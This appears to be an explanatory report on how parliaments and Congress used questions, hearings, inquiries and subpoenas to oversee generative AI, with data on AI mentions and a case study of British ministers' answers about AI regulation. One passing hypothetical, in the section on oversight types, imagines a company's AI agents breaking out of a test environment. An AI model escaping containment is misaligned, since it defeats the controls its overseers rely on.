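# How legislatures used questions, inquiries and hearings to oversee generative AI

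## What can a legislature use to oversee a new technology?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. Researchers had worked on it for years, but few legislators had reason to consider it until November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that people could use in a web browser. Millions tried it within weeks, and legislators soon faced questions about jobs, schoolwork, copyright and fraud. Most countries had no law on generative AI at the time.

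Some legislatures had completed inquiries into AI before ChatGPT came out. The Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, ran a study commission on AI from 2018 to 2020, in which outside experts sat alongside members of parliament. The British House of Lords appointed an AI committee in 2017, and the European Parliament had a special committee on AI from 2020 to 2022.

Legislatures can oversee AI without an AI law. Oversight means finding out what governments and companies do and holding them to account for it, and it often comes before legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and staff of the US Congress, lists gathering information for possible laws among the main purposes of oversight. Legislators have roughly seven ways to conduct it.

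| Tool | Who can start it | Who answers | After a refusal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral question | A member who wins a slot | A minister | Bad publicity | Minutes, after a wait of up to weeks |
| Written question | Any member | A minister, in writing | The member asks again or complains | One to two weeks |
| Committee inquiry | A committee | Witnesses, then the government | Summons, then contempt | Months |
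| Hearing | A committee, often its chair | Witnesses | Summons or subpoena | Hours, plus preparation |
| Letter to a company | Any member | Nobody has to | A committee may follow with an order | Days to write |
| Order for documents | Usually a committee | Whoever holds the papers | Contempt or a lawsuit | Weeks to years |
| Request to an audit or research office | Members or committees | The office | The member looks elsewhere | Often months |

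### Questions to ministers

Britain is a good example because Canada and Australia took many of their parliamentary habits from it. On most sitting days the House of Commons sets aside an hour for question time (Canadians call it question period), when members question ministers aloud in the chamber. Each department answers questions once every five sitting weeks, and the Prime Minister answers every Wednesday at midday, according to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024). More members want to ask than there is time for, so a random ballot decides who can, as UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Questions* explains. The minister answers the chosen question from a prepared text and must then respond to related supplementary questions. Topical questions follow, which members ask without notice.

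The exchange is valuable mainly because it is public and quick, but getting the chance to ask a question is a lottery. One MP told a Commons committee in June 2026 that applications for an oral question failed about 95 per cent of the time (Beyond the Vote, *Committee oral evidence*, 2026). When something happens suddenly, a member can instead ask the Speaker that morning for an urgent question. If the Speaker agrees, a minister comes to the chamber the same day and usually takes questions for between half an hour and an hour.

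Written questions (in Australia, questions on notice) are less theatrical than oral ones and draw more detailed answers. Clerks check that each question follows the rules and concerns something a minister is responsible for, and then civil servants in the department draft the reply. In the 2019–21 Parliament, members of the Commons asked over 300 written questions per sitting day on average, according to the Civil Service's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021). Departments aim to answer within five working days, and an answer counts as late after ten. Ministers answer for arm's-length public bodies, which cannot reply themselves. Ministers also answer written questions about the AI Security Institute, the government body that has tested advanced AI models since 2023.

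A department can refuse to answer a question if finding the information would cost more than £850, though it should still provide whatever is readily available. It can also withhold information whose release would harm the public interest. One sample refusal in the guide is that disclosure would "prejudice commercial interests", which could cover much of what a technology company tells a ministry in confidence. The member can complain, reword the question or raise the matter orally, but cannot force the department to answer. In March 2026 a member asked the Leader of the House, Alan Campbell, what MPs could do about overdue replies. Campbell replied in April that timely answers were expected and that the Procedure Committee monitors departments' performance (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). Under the Ministerial Code, a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected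 to offer to resign.

### Inquiries, hearings and letters

Members can question only the government in the chamber, so they need a committee to hear from companies, researchers or illustrators. In a committee inquiry, a small group of members from several parties picks a subject, calls for written evidence, invites witnesses to give evidence and answer questions at hearings, and publishes a report with recommendations. The British government then has to give the committee a formal reply, called the government response, by convention within two months.

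Most witnesses come when asked. According to *In contempt?*, Hannah White's explainer for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, a committee can formally summon a witness who refuses, and embarrassment is usually enough to make them come. Rupert and James Murdoch agreed to give evidence on phone hacking only after they received a summons. If the witness still refuses, the committee can report them to the House, which may find them in contempt, meaning that they obstructed its work. The House can do little after that, and the Commons has not fined anyone for contempt since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880.

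The case of Dominic Cummings, the former campaign director of Vote Leave, shows how little a witness has to fear from refusing to appear before a House of Commons committee. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* recounts that Cummings declined to appear before a committee investigating "fake news", which then invoked its formal powers. The chair of the Committee of Privileges said that the House "admonished" him. In 2022 the Privileges Committee concluded that only legislation could deal with people who refuse to appear. It drafted a bill that would make ignoring a summons without reasonable excuse a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison. Parliament does not appear to have passed such a law.

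White writes that British committees can ask ministers to appear but cannot compel them. Sustainable Governance Indicators, a comparison of democracies by country experts, describes the committees as "requiring" ministers to appear. White's version looks right, because in 2021 the Privileges Committee listed summoning ministers among the new powers it was not seeking, according to UK Parliament's transcript of the session.

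The easiest tool to use is a letter. Any legislator can write to a chief executive and publish the letter, but the company is free to ignore it. The company has more reason to answer if the letter comes from a committee that could order it to hand over documents. Legislators can also ask others to investigate. Members of Congress may ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and many legislatures have research offices that brief members on request. These requests take little of a member's time, but the results can take a long time to arrive.

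### Why Congress works differently

The US Congress has no question time because the Constitution bars its members from holding executive office, so no ministers sit in the chamber to answer questions. In a parliamentary system, ministers usually do sit in the chamber, and the government lasts only while a majority tolerates it. Members of Norway's parliament who dislike a minister's answer can propose a vote of no confidence.

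The governing parties usually hold the majority and would rather not embarrass their own ministers, so some parliaments give rights to the minority. In Germany, a quarter of the members can demand a committee of inquiry, a special body that investigates possible misconduct by the government. Sustainable Governance Indicators reports that the opposition requested around three-quarters of the 46 such committees set up between 1949 and 2020. In July 2023, however, for the first time in the Federal Republic's history, the governing coalition rejected a request that had enough signatures, and the opposition went to the Constitutional Court. Elsewhere, custom matters more than law. In Switzerland, ministers normally come when a committee summons them, although the summons does not formally bind them.

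Congress relies on its committees, which have influence over federal agencies because Congress sets the agencies' budgets and the Senate confirms their leaders. Committees can also subpoena officials, companies and private citizens, which legally requires them to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair do so without the consent of the other party's senior member. Individual members cannot issue subpoenas or hold official hearings, so a lone senator worried about chatbots must rely on letters, publicity and requests to the auditors.

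Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* (2019) counted four times since 2008 that the House had held a current or former official in criminal contempt. None of the cases went to a grand jury. The House also sued in three of them and got much of what it wanted after prolonged litigation. A later suit, over testimony from former White House counsel Donald McGahn, went through two rulings by a three-judge panel and one by the full appeals court before the parties agreed to a closed-door interview.

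On paper, Congress has more power to get information from an AI company than from a White House adviser. The company has no executive privilege (the president's claim to withhold certain information), and courts let Congress investigate almost any subject on which it could legislate. False statements to a committee are a crime even when the witness is not under oath.

Committees still prefer requests to subpoenas, since many people comply and asking is faster. *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2025) reports that the House committee held 141 hearings, issued over 50 subpoenas and sent nearly 700 investigative letters across all subjects in 2023 and 2024.

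### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature with oversight tools must still decide when to use them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) divides oversight into two kinds. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators take the initiative and check a sample of agencies' actions to find and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine official decisions and complain, and they step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a legislature that waits for alarms is not necessarily neglecting its job, because patrols take a lot of resources and the people affected by a decision have good reason to watch it.

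Patrol oversight is routine, as when a science committee questions the head of a government AI testing body every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Alarm oversight responds to a specific problem. For example, a committee might open an investigation because a company's AI agents have broken out of a test environment.

The fire-alarm model fits AI companies less well than it fits government agencies. The Congressional Research Service illustrates it with the 2014 scandal over long waits at American veterans' hospitals, where some patients had died while on the waiting lists. The media and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported the problem, and Congress investigated and passed a law. That alarm worked because an official watchdog had access to the records. Unless a law creates a similar watchdog for a private AI company, the people best placed to notice trouble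 are its employees, who may have much to lose by speaking up.

### What oversight capacity consists of

How much these tools achieve depends on a legislature's oversight capacity, meaning the powers and resources it can use. Its legal power is the easiest part to look up, and includes whom a committee can compel and who enforces the order. This power is limited by borders. A British committee's summons binds only people in the United Kingdom, but most of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) are based abroad.

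The right to demand answers is of little use to a member who lacks the expertise to tell a full answer from an evasive one. US committees can get this expertise by hiring consultants, employing academics or borrowing staff from federal departments, though borrowed staff may be reluctant to criticise the department that lent them.

The Congressional Research Service notes that members of Congress and their staff have limited time for oversight, and elections can also cut it short. When Britain calls a general election, Parliament dissolves and all Commons business ends, including unfinished inquiries. The political writer James Burnham complained in 1959 that witnesses before Congress could defeat an inquiry with little risk to themselves, because a new Congress with new interests would arrive before anyone had settled the question of punishment.

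A committee with the power to demand information still has to know what to ask for. Senate investigators learned of Richard Nixon's Oval Office tapes because John Dean, a White House adviser, testified that a taping system might exist, and committee staff then asked another official about it. A committee that does not know an AI company ran a particular safety test will not order the results. Where no law requires the company to disclose such information, outsiders depend on voluntary access, meaning the company chooses to let them test its models or see its records.

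The remaining part is follow-up, or checking what happened afterwards. American appropriations committees are well placed to do this because an agency that ignores their non-binding instructions risks losing money the following year. A British committee has to get the minister to appear again. The Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees, asked in its *Letter from the Chair to the Leader of the House* (2026) for cabinet ministers to appear before their committees at least three times a year and for the government to avoid cancelling at short notice. The Home Affairs Committee had been struggling to secure regular sessions with the Home Secretary.

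## How quickly did parliaments take up AI, and how much did they talk about it?

Legislators rarely use their oversight tools on a subject until enough of them take an interest in it. Researchers have measured interest in AI mainly by counting speeches, sittings and witnesses. By these counts, legislators were discussing AI well before ChatGPT and discussed it much more afterwards, but it still came up in fewer than 2% of speeches in early 2026.

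### Growth before and after ChatGPT

The longest record comes from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. For *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), the consultancy McKinsey searched the proceedings of the American, British and Canadian legislatures for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In 2020, mentions rose in the United States and Britain and fell in Canada. Bloomberg Government, a research service, separately counted mentions of AI in bills, committee reports and papers by Congress's own researchers, and found more than three times as many in 2019–20 as in the previous Congress.

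By 2025 Stanford had widened the search to 75 countries and territories. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 1,557 mentions for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, a rise of 21.3 per cent. The 2024 figure was more than nine times the 2016 figure. Each "mention" is a session whose minutes or transcript included "artificial intelligence" in the local language, counted once however often the phrase came up. A sitting in which one member named AI in passing therefore counts as much as a full day's debate on it. The 2021 edition counted individual remarks in Britain and Canada, and events such as the reading of a bill in the United States, so the two editions' figures cannot be combined into one series.

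The clearest sign of a jump after ChatGPT comes from the US Congress. Stanford found 136 mentions of AI in committee reports from 2023–24, up 83.8 per cent on the previous Congress, which implies about 74 in 2021–22. Bloomberg Government, using a different search, counted 70 committee reports on AI for 2019–20. If these figures are roughly comparable, committees' interest in AI barely changed between 2019–20 and 2021–22, then nearly doubled in 2023–24.

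Hearings grew even faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) replaces the worldwide count of mentions with a count of witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress. There were 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and 102 in 2025.

### AI as a share of what members said

A raw count also rises whenever a parliament sits more often. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) avoid this in *Meeting the Coming Wave* by measuring AI as a share of all the speeches members made. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, leaving out procedural remarks and anything the chair said. The collection includes Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany, France, Japan, India and Kenya, but not the European Parliament, because it is not a national parliament. A country qualified if its official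 records let the researchers separate speeches and identify speakers, so the sample is varied but not random.

They found the relevant speeches in two steps. First they searched with word lists in each language, covering AI, automation and related technology. They made the lists broad because a later step could remove irrelevant speeches but not recover missed ones. The search produced 19,411 candidates, about 1.3 per cent of the total.

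Then a large language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each candidate speech in its original language and judged whether the speaker had connected AI with work. It labelled a speech directly relevant if the speaker tied AI explicitly to jobs, wages, skills or control over workers, and indirectly relevant if the link was looser, as in a speech about productivity. The model kept 5,317 speeches, of which 3,076 were directly relevant. The researchers did not tell it the speaker's party, whether that party was in government, or what they expected to find.

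To check the model, the lead human coder labelled 538 speeches, and the model agreed on relevance in 97.8 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.947 out of a possible 1. A second coder then read 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were hard to classify. Agreement on these fell to 85.8 per cent, with a kappa of 0.679, which is still respectable for such cases.

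AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026. These figures come from the word search, before the model had discarded anything, so they can include speeches about older kinds of automation. They are less certain than the human check might suggest, because the coders tested the narrower question of whether speeches were about AI and work.

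Over the same period, the share of those AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that speeches on AI and work grew from about 0.2 to nearly 0.6 per cent of everything members said, accounting for roughly three-fifths of the growth in talk about AI. The collection starts in January 2023, however, so it cannot show how much changed when ChatGPT came out.

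### Which parliaments talked most

In Stanford's count of legislative sessions that mentioned AI, Spain led in 2024 with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. Spain also led for 2016 to 2024 as a whole, with 1,200, followed by Britain with 710 and Ireland with 659. Eighteen of the 75 places counted had no mentions in 2024.

Spain's lead may be partly due to record-keeping. A plenary chamber rarely sits 314 times in a year, so the Spanish figure probably includes committee meetings, which other parliaments may publish elsewhere or not at all. China is at the other extreme. Its National People's Congress meets once a year and does not publish full proceedings. Stanford searched only the premier's annual report on the government's work.

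Chueri and Törnberg ranked parliaments by the share of speeches about AI and work, and Taiwan and Singapore came highest. Taiwan is not among the 75 places Stanford covers. The researchers advise caution about national rankings because parliaments differ in how they debate and what they transcribe.

The broadest source is *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a tracker run by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the international organisation of national parliaments. The IPU first compiled it in February 2025 and updates it monthly with information from parliaments. By 25 May 2026 it listed activity in 68 countries, about a third of the world's total. A country may be missing because its parliament has done nothing about AI or because the IPU has not yet picked up its work.

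Parliaments set up bodies to deal with AI at different times. A committee of Israel's parliament created a subcommittee on AI and advanced technologies in July 2023, and a committee of Poland's lower house created one on AI and algorithm transparency in January 2024. Ireland's joint committee on AI dates from May 2025 and Malta's standing committee on information technology and AI from July 2025. EU members had less to legislate on at home because the EU's AI Act already covered much of the subject.

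### Whether to enable AI or restrict it

Chueri and Törnberg also examined what members wanted to do about AI, but only in the 5,317 speeches on AI and work, so their results do not cover how members divided over deepfakes, military uses or the safety of frontier AI.

The language model labelled these speeches by diagnosis (whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to workers or an opportunity) and by response (such as regulation or training). A speech could have more than one label of each kind. Measured against the human coder's labels, the model's F1 score was 0.893 for diagnosis and 0.878 for response. F1 falls when the model adds a wrong label or misses a right one, and a perfect score is 1.

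More than half of the responses that speakers mentioned were about speeding AI up. The table gives each response's share of the total and the topics within it. The researchers grouped the topics by computer and then reviewed the groups by hand, and they treat this part as exploratory.

| Response | Share of mentions | Topics within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enable and invest | 55.2% | National growth and investment (39.1%); adoption, productivity and public-sector capacity (31.3%); AI infrastructure and industrial strategy (17.2%); help for smaller firms (12.4%) |
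| Regulate or restrict | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%); protection against job losses (27.2%); regulation designed to leave room for innovation (23.7%); management by algorithm, platform work and human oversight (13.0%) |
| Train | 20.6% | Reskilling employees (45.6%); AI talent and research (28.9%); schools and future skills (25.5%) |
| Compensate | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%); shorter working hours (36.0%) |

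The second row shows that protecting writers, artists and the media was the largest topic among calls for regulation. Software that monitors or manages workers came last, although workplace control was the second most common threat members described, after job losses.

Parties raised AI and work about equally often but described it very differently. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to workers. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers called it an opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often. The radical left mostly wanted to regulate AI, greens split evenly between regulating and enabling it, and every other party family leaned towards enabling it. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found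 that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support such parties.

Government and opposition also differed, though by less. Chueri and Törnberg compared the two while holding party family, country and year constant, so that a left-wing government would not look cautious just because it was left-wing. Members of governing parties were somewhat more likely to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, while opposition members were more likely to talk about threats and regulation. Both mentioned training about equally often.

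The study does not show that taking office changes anyone's mind, though that would be a plausible explanation for the pattern, since a government has an economy to run and usually an AI strategy to defend. The pattern also matters for oversight because, on the evidence about work, the members with the most control over what committees investigate were on average less worried.

### What the counts can and cannot show

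Counts of AI mentions are good evidence of attention. They show that AI reached legislatures early, that interest kept growing after the first excitement, and which parties raised which worries. Attention may also be linked to lawmaking. Stanford found that countries whose legislators mentioned AI more often had generally passed more AI-related laws, though Belgium, Portugal and Russia were exceptions. It is hard to tell whether the attention or the lawmaking came first, because debating an AI bill itself produces mentions.

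Scrutiny is much harder to count, and the largest collection leaves out most of the places where it happens. Chueri and Törnberg used only plenary speeches from lower houses or single-chamber parliaments. This excludes committee hearings and written answers, including those to the growing number of written questions about AI in Britain. It also excludes upper houses, including the House of Lords, the US Senate and the Australian Senate, whose select committee on AI held six public hearings in 2024.

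The gap is widest for the United States, where members do nearly all their questioning in committee. In countries with question time, the chamber's records should include some questioning, but the study does not separate it out. Its records list the country, date, sitting, debate, speaker and party along with the text, but not whether the member was asking a question, answering one or making a speech.

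The Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker includes committees, but it also counts inquiries, reports, resolutions, working groups and policy discussions. Some entries describe oversight in the full sense. In March 2025, Burkina Faso's transitional assembly asked the minister for digital transition to explain the country's progress on AI. Dutch MPs passed a motion in February 2025 requesting a report on ministries' progress in registering their high-risk AI systems. Norway's parliament unanimously backed its Auditor General's call for clearer rules on AI in government.

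Other entries have little to do with holding anyone to account. New Zealand's includes a talk with an American AI expert that the US embassy had suggested, and Panama's includes a conference on parliaments' own use of AI. Denmark's includes a proposal for an independent AI oversight board that its parliament did not adopt. Argentina's includes a resolution that members were still discussing when the organisation wrote the entry. It would ask the security ministry to describe its new AI unit. All of these countries count equally towards the 68.

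Stanford's witness figures come closest to measuring questioning, since a witness at a hearing has to respond to members in public. But the figures only count the people who came to Congress, 131 in 2023, and don't show whether any of them told members something new. To measure scrutiny, a researcher would have to read the exchanges and note what members asked for, what they received and whether they followed up.

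## What did ministers and officials reveal when they were questioned?

British written questions are the easiest exchanges between members and ministers to follow over several years. Parliament publishes each question next to its answer, with the dates of both, and sites such as Parallel Parliament republish them.

Other parliaments have different rules for questions. In Canada's question period, members give ministers no notice, and the Speaker allows about 35 seconds for each question and each answer, which leaves little room for detail. Members can ask for detail in writing, but each may have only four written questions waiting at a time, according to the Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), a submission to a Commons inquiry. India's lower house, the Lok Sabha, gives the first hour of each sitting day to questions (Adhya and Sanyal, *What Does the Indian Parliament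 Discuss?*, 2023). Australian senators can also question ministers and civil servants about their departments' spending in committee hearings called Senate estimates. An official who cannot answer on the spot takes the question on notice, and the department replies in writing later.

### The first questions about ChatGPT

The first questions were about schools and universities. On 10 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a British MP asked the education secretary how it would affect academic integrity in universities. Robert Halfon, an education minister, replied eight days later that the Office for AI, a government unit, was working on an "agile and adaptable regulatory framework". On 19 January, the UK Parliament listed an oral question about pupils using AI software, particularly in creative subjects. A peer then asked about open-book exams. Baroness Barran replied in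 February that the education department was "assessing the risks and opportunities", according to Parallel Parliament.

Within a month, on 8 February, a peer asked whether the Online Safety Bill, then before Parliament, would cover ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot. Lord Parkinson, the minister, replied that the government had designed the bill to be "technology-neutral", according to Parallel Parliament. The next day an MP asked what the government had done to assess the safety of "human-level machine learning systems". Paul Scully, then a science minister, replied that officials were preparing a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) and that the government favoured a "context-based approach" to regulation, according to Parallel Parliament.

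*Artificial Intelligence Technologies/ChatGPT* (2023), from Singapore's Ministry of Education, records a 6 February question from Tan Wu Meng, a member of parliament, about coursework and open-book assessments. The education minister, Chan Chun Sing, compared ChatGPT to a calculator, which helps pupils who have already learned the basics. By the end of the month, members were asking about the government's own use of ChatGPT. Yip Hon Weng asked which reports civil servants would still write entirely by themselves and how the government would check the accuracy of the others, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT* (2023). Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, answered in the chamber.

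In Australia, Julian Hill, a member of the governing Labor Party, used ChatGPT to write part of a speech in February 2023. Hill called for a white paper or an inquiry into AI's risks and benefits, the Taipei Times reported, and warned that people might fail to control a system more intelligent than themselves. Unlike a question, a speech does not require a minister to reply.

In late March 2023 Kazuma Nakatani, a Japanese opposition lawmaker, asked Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in committee about a coronavirus bill, using wording that ChatGPT had drafted. Kishida's reply was about the bill, not AI.

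India's government gave the most definite early answer. In April 2023 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told the Lok Sabha in writing that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. British legislators had heard only that work was under way.

### Facts, commitments, restatements and refusals

Legislators got facts most reliably when they asked narrow questions about the government's own conduct. In May 2023 an MP asked whether Foreign Office staff could use ChatGPT on the department's computers in Britain and abroad. The department replied that ChatGPT and similar products were "not accessible" from its corporate IT, according to Parallel Parliament. The site also records a companion question about how many times staff had opened such chatbots in the previous year. The minister, David Rutley, began his answer with the same general sentence about managing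 applications securely that appeared in the first reply. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told a Senate estimates hearing that month that it had restricted its staff's access to ChatGPT.

Some of the facts ministers gave in answers were already public. In November 2024 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told a peer about a test of GOV.UK Chat, a prototype chatbot for the government's website. He said nearly 70 per cent of users had found its responses useful and 80 per cent of its answers were accurate, according to Parallel Parliament. The Government Digital Service had already published the first figure in January, but the minister's answer put both on the parliamentary record.

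The Conservative MP David Reed asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to US counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, or about proposals to let the US government halt AI development. In an answer of 3 December 2026, published by UK Parliament, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied that the two countries "regularly" discussed AI, but did not say whether either subject had come up. He did make one commitment that members can check later, which was that the AI Security Institute would release details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

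Many answers restated existing policy or law. When the Labour MP Darren Jones asked in 2023 how the government would protect elections from AI-made videos and audio, the science secretary, Chloe Smith, replied that Britain already had a "fully developed regime of electoral law", LBC's *MPs raise concerns about AI ‘explosion’ and call for UK to form global standards* reported. In December 2025, an MP cited a University of Oxford press release on how chatbots can influence political beliefs, and asked about their effect on election campaigns and about regulation. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister, wrote that the AI Security Institute was researching the effects of AI, and named mental health as a concern. He did not mention elections or regulation in his answer, which is published on Parallel Parliament.

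Lord Parkinson had offered "technology-neutral" as reassurance that the Online Safety Bill would keep up with chatbots. In December 2025, after the bill had become law, an MP asked what proportion of chatbots used live search. Narayan did not give one but said that the Act covered chatbots that let users share content with one another or that searched live websites, according to Parallel Parliament. Narayan added that the government was considering how AI chatbots interacted with the Act, so ministers were still working out an answer to the question that the peer had asked in February 2023.

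Outright refusals are supposed to be rare. In March 2026 Campbell, the Leader of the House, reminded an MP that the Ministerial Code tells ministers to be "as open as possible with Parliament and the public", according to Parallel Parliament. The £850 cost threshold is 1.4 times the current £600 limit for freedom of information requests, rounded to the nearest £50, according to the same site.

A refusal also affects other members. Once a department declines to answer on a subject, clerks stop accepting similar questions to it. This "block" can last until the end of the parliamentary session, though members can still put their questions to other departments. Farrah Bhatti, who heads the Table Office, the team of clerks that processes questions, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee in June 2026 that departments did not always understand the effect of a refusal (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

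Opposition members complain more about evasion than about formal refusal. The Conservative Alex Burghart told the House of Commons Procedure Committee in April 2026 that colleagues had asked for about five months how much the government had spent on refurbishing Downing Street. They made no progress until they filed a freedom of information request, which any member of the public can do. Unlike an MP whose question goes unanswered, someone who makes such a request can appeal against a refusal. Burghart had raised the general problem in January with the minister responsible, Darren Jones, who agreed that it was unacceptable. Jones had asked about elections from the opposition benches in 2023.

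Civil servants who draft answers to parliamentary questions know how much their departments like to disclose. In Civil Service World's *Can ChatGPT do a civil servant's job?*, an official at the Department for Work and Pensions who tested the chatbot on a parliamentary question described its draft as "more frank and open than we might be happy to clear".

### A British promise, answer by answer

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that offered "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* noted that the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, was softer. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the speech included no specific AI bill. Members then repeatedly asked about the legislation,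 and the table shows how ministers replied.

| Date of answer | Who answered | Wording | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2024 | Feryal Clark, science department | "we will establish appropriate legislation", after a public consultation | Parallel Parliament |
| 31 July 2024 | Science department | The government "will establish binding regulations" | Parallel Parliament |
| 18 September 2024 | Science department | It has set out "its intention to legislate" | Parallel Parliament |
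| 10 October 2024 | Feryal Clark | "we continue to develop our proposed approach" | Parallel Parliament |
| 19 November 2024 | Feryal Clark | It "remains focused on its intention to introduce binding requirements" | Parallel Parliament |
| 10 December 2024 | Lord Vallance, science department | It is "committed to establishing appropriate rules" | UK Parliament |
| 15 January 2025 | Science department | It "has set out its intention to deliver on the manifesto commitment" | UK Parliament |
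| 28 September 2026 | Lord Wood, Foreign Office | It is "committed to a context-based regulatory approach" | UK Parliament |
| 3 December 2026 | Chris Elmore, Foreign Office | The Prime Minister wants international agreement on "four key guardrails" | UK Parliament |

The government's wording became less definite between July 2024 and January 2025. In July it said it "will establish" rules, and by September it had an "intention" to do so. By January it had set out an intention to deliver on a commitment to introduce requirements, which is several steps removed from promising a bill. Neither Clark's answer in July nor the department's in January gave a date.

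The word "binding" is a less reliable guide to policy because it appeared in some answers and not others. Clark did not use it on 25 July, but the department did six days later. Lord Vallance left it out in December 2024, and it reappeared within five weeks. Officials draft these answers from standard lines and adapt them to each question, so a single omission may not signal a change in policy.

The January 2025 answer added that the promised requirements would build on voluntary commitments companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and that the proposals would make the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, permanent. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap.

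By September 2026 ministers were using different language. Liam Byrne, that committee's chair, had written to Narayan, by then minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without ruling any in or out. Five days later Lord Wood told a peer that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Scully had said something similar in February 2023, under the Conservative government before Labour took office.

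The 2026 answers are weaker evidence than the earlier ones. Both came from the Foreign Office in reply to questions about other countries, so there was less reason to mention a domestic bill. But Lord Wood did describe domestic policy, and he left out the promise about the most powerful models.

A minister, Narayan (2026), volunteered the most concrete plan in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the House on 12 October. Narayan said that the government was considering how to strengthen a cyber security bill already before the Lords, for example by having near misses identified and reported. Narayan also disclosed that the government had spent recent weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Ministers had often described this access as a British strength, but the statement shows that they had needed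 to negotiate to keep it.

No written answer in the table withdrew the promise of binding rules, so a member would have had to compare the latest answer with those from two years earlier to see that the policy had changed. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more direct outside Parliament. He told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that an AI law was not something one country could pass (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

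### Why did written questions double?

By this time, members were asking far more written questions on every subject. MPs and peers asked 90,331 in 2025, up from 49,125 in 2024, according to Sky News. The health, education and housing departments each received about twice as many as the year before. A general election closed Parliament for several weeks in 2024, which exaggerates the rise a little, but the Hansard Society's daily figures avoid this problem. MPs asked an average of 296 questions per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, 451 in the first half of 2025 and 604 in the second. In India, Adhya and Sanyal counted 78,989 questions in the Lok Sabha's entire 2014–19 term, slightly fewer than British MPs asked in 2025 alone.

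Senior government sources blamed AI, telling Sky News that some questions were so obscure, and others so generic, that a chatbot could have written them all. This is only a suspicion, and no MP Sky News approached admitted to using AI for questions. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative who asked 150 questions in the second half of 2024 and 1,683 in the same months of 2025, said he keeps a running list on his phone. Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrats' chief whip, told the Procedure Committee that one colleague thought writing the prompt would take longer than writing the question.

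The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. ChatGPT had been available for nearly two years by the second half of 2024, when MPs asked 317 questions per sitting day, barely more than the long-run average. But MPs may have started using it seriously only later, and the tools had improved by then. The Hansard Society listed AI as one of seven possible factors, none of them easy to measure. The others include easier online submission, more staff, and websites that publish how many questions each MP has asked.

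Many MPs blamed the increase in questions on poor answers, which they said forced them to ask again. The Hansard Society partly tested this by counting questions that began "Pursuant to the Answer of", followed by a date, which members often use when they are unhappy with an answer. These made up 5.4 per cent of questions in the second half of 2024 and 6.8 per cent a year later, so they account for less than a tenth of the increase between the two periods. Members can ask again without this wording, so the true share of follow-ups is probably higher, but it would have to be far higher to explain the doubling in questions.

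The rise was fairly broad, though a small group of enthusiasts explains part of it. Ten MPs asked 22 per cent of all questions in the second half of 2025, but their share had been almost the same in the first half, and the typical MP was also asking slightly more. Opposition members asked most of the questions. No Labour MP was among the top 20, and Labour members who asked anything averaged 34 questions in those six months, against 124 for everyone else.

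### What the extra questions cost

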